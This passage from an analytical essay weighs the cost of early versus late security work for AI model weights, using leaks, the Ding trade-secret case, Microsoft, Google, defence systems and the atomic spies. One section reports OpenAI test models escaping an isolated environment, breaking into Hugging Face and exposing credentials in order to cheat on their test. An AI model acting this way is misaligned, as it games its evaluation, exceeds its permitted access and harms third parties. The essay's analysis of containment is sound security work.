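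The lack of public signs of theft is some evidence that no Chinese company has used stolen American weights in a public product. Such a product should have matched the best American models, but Chinese models have stayed several months behind. This is very weak evidence against a state secretly running a stolen model to find flaws in other people's software.

### Two models that leaked

In two well-known leaks of weights, the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so neither leak contradicts the report's finding. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download that in about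 three hours.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a surprisingly good model on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, then said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The model was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model. The watermark did not prevent the leak, and Mistral could not get the file back.

Both companies could have prevented this without a shielded building by keeping the weights on their own machines and letting outsiders send questions to the model, as OpenAI already did. But Meta wanted researchers to be able to examine the model's internals, which they can't do through such an interface.

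The leaks probably did little damage to either company's lead. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023, and Mistral released a stronger model a month after its leak. Nobody can tell how much time the leaked files saved other developers, because Meta soon released a better model.

### The engineer who took Google's AI secrets

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software for its AI supercomputers, which gave him access to many of the documents he later took. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied text from them into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded these to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google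 engineer’s AI secrets case*. That averages about 40 pages a day, which could easily pass for ordinary work.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government classed 105 of the documents as trade secrets. They covered Google's AI chips, the machines around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system. To use the documents, a rival would first have to design and manufacture hardware or adapt the ideas to chips it already had, whereas it could run stolen weights without doing either.

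Google took reasonable precautions by ordinary standards. It had guards, cameras, two-factor logins and a system that monitored certain outgoing transfers. Software also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding still uploaded files for almost a year without anyone stopping him.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and didn't mention the earlier uploads. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up called Zhisuan. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. An employee had meanwhile been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work.

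Google had the evidence in its own records for up to 19 months before anyone looked at it. A lead of six to eight months would have run out long before the company discovered the theft.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

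On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the decision on espionage (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that it says financed Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

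There is no sign that Google's lead shrank. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss, and MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they cited the judge's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. This finding is good evidence of what Ding achieved, but weaker evidence of what a competent company would have done with the same files.

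Quick measures would probably have stopped Ding, or caught him much sooner. Google could have blocked uploads to personal accounts from laptops with access to chip designs, or had someone review repeated uploads by the same person. Letting fewer people read the files might not have excluded him, because according to the indictment, Google already restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them, and he was one. None of these measures would have stopped him from photographing his screen or taking what he remembered.

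Some of the expensive defences for model weights would not have stopped Ding. If each of the 14,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, the files totalled 1.4 gigabytes. Over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, they would have taken under 20 minutes to transfer, compared with 33 days for a 3.6-terabyte model.

### Anthropic's accidents in spring 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three security lapses at Anthropic within a few weeks. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before the planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, a group of unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself, on the day Anthropic began releasing the model to selected organisations.

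The users could run Mythos Preview, but nobody has reported that they copied its weights. Access without the weights does much less damage, because a company can close an account and check its records to see what people asked the model to do. Closing the account stops most of the loss, as it does in Majumdar and Chavan's model. The users keep whatever they learned before then, and they may have collected answers for distillation, but the essay doesn't say what they did.

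Tighter controls on contractors could probably have prevented the access. Anthropic could have tied each login to a particular person and machine, kept the number of accounts low and watched for unusual use. A company can do this in days or weeks for its own accounts. Making sure every partner has good security takes longer, and a model that is useful to many organisations will have many partners.

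The exposed source code can't be taken back, since anyone may have kept a copy. Google DeepMind argues that weights alone give a thief only part of a research system, and code like this is another part. A good programming tool lets a model navigate a large project, run tests and correct its mistakes. A rival with its own strong model might learn something from Anthropic's tool, although anyone who used the tool could already see much of how it behaved. Code of this kind also goes out of date quickly, and the benefit to rivals is unknown.

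The essay says that these "blunders" show a low baseline of security at Anthropic, but it also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, the level that should hold off criminal gangs. Both could be true, because a company can guard its weights well and still make mistakes with a website. The two March errors therefore give little information about how hard it would be to steal Anthropic's weights. An automatic check before publication might have caught both.

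### What prevention and repair cost

The table compares the incidents. The measures in the third column are guesses about what would have worked, since nobody can rerun the events with better security.

| Incident | What got out | Quick measure that might have stopped it | Known effect on the victim's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Keep the weights in-house | None measured |
| OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Private technical information | Unclear from public accounts | None measured |
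| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | Chip and software documents | Block or review uploads to personal accounts | None found, and no product |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Keep the weights in-house | None measured |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Automatic check before publication | None measured |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | Stricter contractor accounts | None measured |

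A quick measure might have prevented almost all of these incidents, which is a strong argument for doing the quick measures first. But it doesn't follow that companies can skip the slow ones, because the public hears mostly about people who post files online, pitch to investors or make an honest mistake. A successful attack by an agency with 1,000 specialists and a tampered chip would not appear in the table, so the table can't show how often only a slow measure would have helped.

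Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its systems, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that it enforces the limit in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. A network limit is faster to introduce than a hardware one and might well stop a criminal, but an attacker who takes control of the network equipment may be able to remove it.

The thefts may have done harm even though the last column is empty, because the available measurements are too coarse to rule it out. Estimates differ by two months or more depending on the method, so no one could have detected a theft that saved a rival one month of work. A theft of the newest weights, followed by their open use, would be much easier to detect.

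The record contains almost no evidence on whether repair cost more than prevention would have. One of the few available figures is the $190,000 that a court ordered Ding to pay, which doesn't measure what the files were worth or what Google later spent on security.

Even quick prevention costs money. If a rule against suspicious uploads raised 150 alarms a day at a large company, and each took 20 minutes to check, the checks would take 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time analysts. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $1.4 million a year, over seven times Ding's restitution. The analysts would also catch other leaks, and preventing one serious theft could save enough to cover decades of their salaries, but Ding's case alone does not show that earlier prevention would have saved Google money.

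The record also doesn't show that repair is becoming more expensive, because the incidents differ too much in what got out and who was responsible. The closest thing to a trend is a change in how developers regard their models. In 2023, Meta lost control of LLaMA and within months was giving its successor away. By 2026, Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and mere use by outsiders counted as a serious breach. This is consistent with the claim that models are becoming more valuable to thieves, but it is weak evidence because the two companies have very different policies on sharing models.

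### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure to contain AI systems and involved no human thief. OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, could attack software. It had made the models less likely to refuse such requests. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as calling the test environment "highly isolated". The environment's only permitted connection was to an internal server that supplied software packages.

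The models found an unknown flaw in that server and reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the test they were taking, and broke in to get information that would let them cheat. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in the week before and warned that the attacker had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

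OpenAI could have installed the packages beforehand and removed the connection. This would have been quick but inconvenient, since researchers would have had to know in advance what every test needed. OpenAI could not have repaired the flaw, because nobody knew about it. RAND's scheme includes independent layers of security for such cases, so that one failure doesn't let an attacker through.

The same isolation would only partly protect against theft. Disconnecting machines completely from outside networks makes it hard for a runaway agent to get out and for a hacker to get in. But an agent's commands often run on different machines from the ones that hold its weights, so isolating the test machines would not protect the weights that a thief would target.

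Limits on outgoing data hinder the theft of model weights much more than they hinder an agent acting on outside systems. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief needs about nine years to copy a 3.6-terabyte model. At the same speed, an agent can send commands to another company's computers, or bring back a megabyte of test answers, in less than two minutes. A developer could therefore have excellent protection against weight theft and still fail to contain its agents.

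A thief may also use methods that were unavailable to OpenAI's agents, which had to work through computers. A thief may bribe an engineer, carry out a disk or tamper with a chip before delivery, and a software barrier around a test would prevent none of these. The agents' escape shows that an isolated network with one convenient opening may not stay isolated, which is a warning for anyone who relies on such a network to guard weights. It doesn't show how the physical defences of SL5 would perform.

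Hugging Face had no lead in frontier AI to lose in the incident. OpenAI may have lost some time in the pauses that followed, but those pauses also had other causes. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack that better containment at OpenAI would have prevented, so it bore part of the cost without having any say in how much OpenAI spent on prevention. Neither company's total cost is public.

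## Late security fixes in software, weapons and government systems

AI companies have not been securing models long enough for anyone to compare early security work with late work. Software makers and armed forces have much longer records, and engineers in both fields have warned for decades that security costs more when it is added late.

That warning is narrower than the argument about delay, which is that retrofits become more expensive the longer they are postponed. Even if a retrofit costs ten times as much as building security in, it could cost the same in the tenth year as in the second.

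### The rule that late fixes cost more

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published a curve, which students still learn, showing how the cost of correcting a mistake rises over the course of a software project. He used figures from large projects of the 1970s at companies such as IBM and TRW. According to DZone's summary, correcting a mistake in the requirements (the statement of what the software should do) costs almost nothing while they are still being written, but up to 100 times as much once the customer has the system. In small projects the increase was closer to fourfold.

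Costs might rise like this because changing one sentence of the requirements late in a project can mean rewriting hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of the manual.

But the evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine sets of figures in support of the rule, but only one set came from real projects, and four were invented examples. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much in large projects, but nobody can check the data behind those ratios. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes Laurent Bossavit, who thought that Boehm's evidence fell short of any reasonable standard of research.

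Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had timed their own work and recorded the stages at which each defect was introduced and fixed. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects fixed in it. The table gives the median times.

| Where the mistake arose | Minutes to fix at the first check | Minutes to fix at the last test with enough data | Ratio |
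|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Code | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |

The largest increase in the medians was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers found when testing separate pieces of code. It was the only increase that passed the researchers' statistical tests. The slowest tenth of fixes also showed no increase resembling Boehm's curve.

The study doesn't prove that late fixes take no longer than early ones. Fixing times varied so much that the tests could have missed a real doubling, though not a hundredfold increase. The median project lasted only 61 days and had a team of six. All the teams used a method that encourages developers to catch mistakes early, and two of the study's authors work for the institute that developed it. The data stop at delivery, where Boehm's curve is steepest, and don't separate serious defects from trivial ones.

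The ratio matters a great deal to a company unsure whether it will ever need a certain protection. If adding it late costs twice as much as building it in, building it in saves money only if the chance of needing it is above 50 per cent. If it costs 100 times as much, a chance above 1 per cent is enough. This calculation ignores thefts before the protection is added, which are the main worry with AI models. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* adds that looking for mistakes early also costs money, sometimes more than finding them later.

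### Ordinary defects and flaws in a design

Most of the defects that Menzies and colleagues counted were small. About a quarter were errors in documentation, and typical fixes took between 10 and 30 minutes. Rebuilding a network or shielding a building takes far longer, so the study provides little evidence about the security work that most worries advocates of an early start.

Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suggest the old rule may still hold for the basic design of something like an aircraft carrier, where a bad early decision can be too expensive to reverse. The software that runs its radar displays is much easier to change, as long as the connections between the parts are well defined.

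One of the older projects they cite, a missile defence system with a million lines of code, supports this. Changes to its design took only about twice the effort of other changes, and the effort per fix rose slowly during the project. Boehm attributed this to the team dealing with the riskiest design decisions first. An AI company could do the same by settling the layout of its buildings and networks early and leaving much of the software for later.

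None of this research supports the claim that the cost of a fix keeps growing with delay. Boehm's curve tracks the cost of fixes from one stage of a project to the next and ends when the system is in use. It gives a reason to act before a chip design goes to the factory or a builder pours the concrete, but it doesn't show whether another year's delay will make things worse for a company that has missed both dates.

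### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told the company's staff to put security first. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reported that Microsoft then interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers for nearly two months to improve Windows security, at a cost of at least $100 million.

That is about $12,000 per engineer, or roughly two months' pay, so it probably leaves out any sales Microsoft lost. The next version of Windows for servers also came out late. Microsoft mainly blamed the security work, but the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) thought other development problems could have been responsible.

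The halt shows that late security work can be very disruptive. It doesn't show that the same work would have cost less in 1995, because nobody knows how much Microsoft would have spent on it then. Dealing with flaws one at a time was expensive too. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, repeats a Microsoft employee's claim that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million, though its author could not confirm the figure. If the figure is right, preventing about 100 such flaws would have covered the cost of the halt.

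Microsoft survived its late start on security, and its products became harder to attack. The company turned the lessons into a permanent set of rules for writing software, the Security Development Lifecycle. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), teams often complained when the rules began to apply to their products. Microsoft's Steve Lipner told Dark Reading, in *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*, that flaws in Windows 7 were much harder to exploit than those in older versions.

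But two months were not enough to clean up years of old code. In January 2003 Russ Cooper, an outside expert, told Redmond Channel Partner that Microsoft still had to do more (*Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, 2003). That August the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that was also in the new server version of Windows, even though that version had gone through the security review.

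Two decades later Microsoft had to make another large effort. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials by using a stolen Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after one replacement caused an outage. A US government review board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. After that intrusion, Russian state hackers got into the email of Microsoft's own leaders. Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and by September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it.

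That is four times as many engineers as in 2002, over a much longer period. But Microsoft had grown from about 50,000 employees to about 228,000, so the share of its staff involved fell from 17 per cent in 2002 to 15 per cent in 2024. The second effort also dealt mostly with cloud services that hardly existed in 2002. The comparison is consistent with a growing company having more to repair, but not with delay making repair take up a larger share of its staff.

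The second effort also shows that early security work needs maintenance. Microsoft had two decades of practice writing secure software and still left an old key in use. An AI company that builds a secure data centre in 2027 will need to keep its keys, software and access lists up to date every year after that.

Microsoft could halt Windows development in 2002 with little risk of losing customers because most of them couldn't easily leave Windows. An AI company's customers can switch more easily, and its closest rivals are only weeks behind, so a two-month halt would probably put it behind them, at least for a while.

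### Google rebuilds its network

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that attackers from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. *9 Years After* (Ellis, 2019) reports that the same attackers targeted at least 20 other organisations in what became known as Operation Aurora.

At the time, most companies treated their internal networks as safe. Someone who got past the outer defences could often move around inside with few further checks. After the attack, Google began to remove this automatic trust. Under its new system, BeyondCorp, access depends on the user's identity and device. An employee in a café goes through the same checks as one at headquarters. Google also stopped giving staff Windows PCs unless they made a business case for one, according to iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*.

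The work took years. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, place the first paper on the design almost five years before their own article, which puts it in late 2014, about five years after the attack. That gap is at least seven times as long as a lead of six to eight months, even though Google had more money and better engineers than nearly any other company.

Google didn't suffer much visible harm from starting late. It remained one of the world's leading technology companies, and Peck, Beske and Saltonstall (2017), who worked there, write that it moved to the new system without reducing productivity. They had an interest in saying so, and there is no public figure for the cost.

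Waiting may even have helped Google choose a better design. If it had spent heavily on network security in 2005, it would probably have followed the usual advice and strengthened the defenses around its network, and it might have had to abandon much of that work a few years later. AI companies that invest early in SL5 also risk wasting their investment, because the draft standard still leaves basic questions open.

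BeyondCorp is a poor model for protecting weights, though. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* describes a system that puts all applications on the public internet, behind checks on users and devices. Under the SL5 draft, the most sensitive machines are instead cut off from outside networks. Both approaches can be right, because tens of thousands of Google employees need email and shared documents every day, but very few people need to read model weights.

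The system also can't stop a disloyal employee with valid access, such as Linwei Ding.

Other organisations have been slower to adopt the same approach, now usually called zero trust. *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed 24 of the US Department of Defense's business IT programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting a 2027 deadline to adopt zero trust. These programmes still had most of the work ahead of them more than 15 years after Google's announcement, even though Google had published its design and the lessons it learned.

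### Weapons that nobody designed to resist hackers

The longest record of late security fixes comes from American weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) traces warnings about the dangers of networked computers back to 1991, but found that until about 2014 the Department of Defense had paid little attention to them when buying weapons. The department protected its office networks but not its weapons. As a result, it probably has a whole generation of weapons whose designers gave too little thought to hackers.

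Between 2012 and 2017, testers found flaws that could keep a weapon from completing its mission in nearly every major weapon programme they tested. One team of two got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing.

GAO states that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in, and some of its examples support this. One programme was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but testing a single fix could take months because a mistake might disable an aircraft or a missile. Some weapons can receive fixes only when they return to a particular base. Connecting a secure new weapon to an insecure old one can also put the new one at risk, so a company or an army that delays securing one system may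 have to repair others as well.

Other examples show simple neglect. Several programmes had never changed their software's default passwords, which anyone could look up online. The developers of one system had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier test. These problems would have been cheap to fix at any time, so they are weak evidence of what a retrofit costs.

Breaking Defense's *Major DoD Acquisition Programs Flounder on Cybersecurity* (2020) describes a later GAO review of 42 major programmes. More than a quarter had become more expensive because of software changes, and changes needed for security were the most common source of software problems. This is consistent with security retrofits being expensive, but GAO admitted that the details were limited, and it is unclear how much of the extra cost came from security or how much of that an earlier start would have saved.

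GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Air Force had added security work to its E-7A radar aircraft after the programme began, and that the original cost estimate had not included it. This work helped to raise the cost of the software. But all of the software costs about $397 million, or 11 per cent of the programme, so late security work on the software can account for at most roughly that share of the total. Changes to hardware could cost much more.

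The stronger lesson from these reviews is that organisations take a long time to change their habits. The department changed its main policy in 2015 to cover survival under cyberattack, but at the end of 2019, 25 of the 42 programmes still did not include cybersecurity among their most important requirements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) examined five programmes and found that three had signed contracts without any security requirements. The Navy now expects to finish its guidance on security requirements in contracts by the end of fiscal year 2028, about 14 years after the department began to take the problem seriously.

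This should worry a developer that expects to fix its culture in a few months. But a military bureaucracy with hundreds of contractors is an extreme case. An AI company can move engineers to security work at short notice, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. Doing the same across several armed services would be hard.

Weapons also stay in use for far longer than AI hardware. A major American weapons programme now takes more than 12 years on average to deliver its first usable version, and the Air Force wants its B-52 bombers to remain a credible deterrent until 2050. A security feature left out of a weapon may therefore be missing for decades. An AI company can correct a similar omission when it next replaces its chips, if the chip maker has had enough notice to add the feature.

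The comparison is less reassuring for AI companies because their models can be stolen. Engineers who repair a missile's flaw before a war prevent the worst damage the flaw could have caused, but fixing a security flaw after a model has been stolen doesn't get the model back.

The US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, suffered a loss of that kind. In an attack that GAO dates to 2014, intruders took background information on 21 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. They had been in the agency's networks for at least 14 months. The agency could improve its defences afterwards, but it couldn't change the stolen fingerprints. This was worse in one respect than the theft of an AI model, because the records will be useful to a foreign spy agency for as long as the people in them are alive.

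### How much time the atomic spies saved

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the design in 1945. Other spies, including the physicist Theodore Hall, had also passed on information.

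Historians disagree about how much this helped. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the time saved at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without American secrets. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, has argued that uranium supply set the pace of the Soviet programme. If so, a better understanding of the design may have saved little time, because the Soviet Union had no fuel for an earlier bomb.

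| Estimate | Time saved by spying | American lead without spying |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee, 1951 | At least 1.5 years | At least 5.6 years |
| Holloway | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 7 years |
| Wellerstein | Perhaps little | Not much more than the actual 4.1 years |

On the first two estimates, spying cost the United States between about a quarter and two-fifths of the lead it would otherwise have had.

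In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which was lighter and considerably more powerful than the copy of the American bomb it had tested in 1949. This suggests that Soviet physicists were at most about two years from an independent bomb in 1949. But they might have finished it sooner if they hadn't also been copying the American one, or later if they hadn't learned so much from the copy. Soviet scientists also spent time checking the stolen information, partly because their leaders feared it was a trick.

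This history supports the claim that a leak can shorten a lead and can't be reversed. It supports early investment much less, because the Manhattan Project invested in security from the start. Its leaders put Los Alamos in a remote place, vetted the staff, censored their letters and limited what most workers knew about the rest of the project. These measures didn't stop Fuchs because he was one of the people who needed the information for their work. He confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test.

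Early security may still have kept the Soviet Union from learning more, or Germany from learning anything during the war. But an AI company that invests early in physical and network security could lose its most important techniques the same way, through a researcher it trusts.

The dispute about uranium has a close parallel in AI, since stolen techniques are of limited use without chips, just as a bomb design is without fuel. But a thief who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model the same day, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors and a plutonium plant before it could use what Fuchs had given it.

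A stolen model goes out of date much faster than the atomic bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave away, since a bomb built from that design would still destroy a city today. Protecting later models can therefore still do a lot of good after a theft, unless the stolen model is good enough at AI research to help the thief build later models too.
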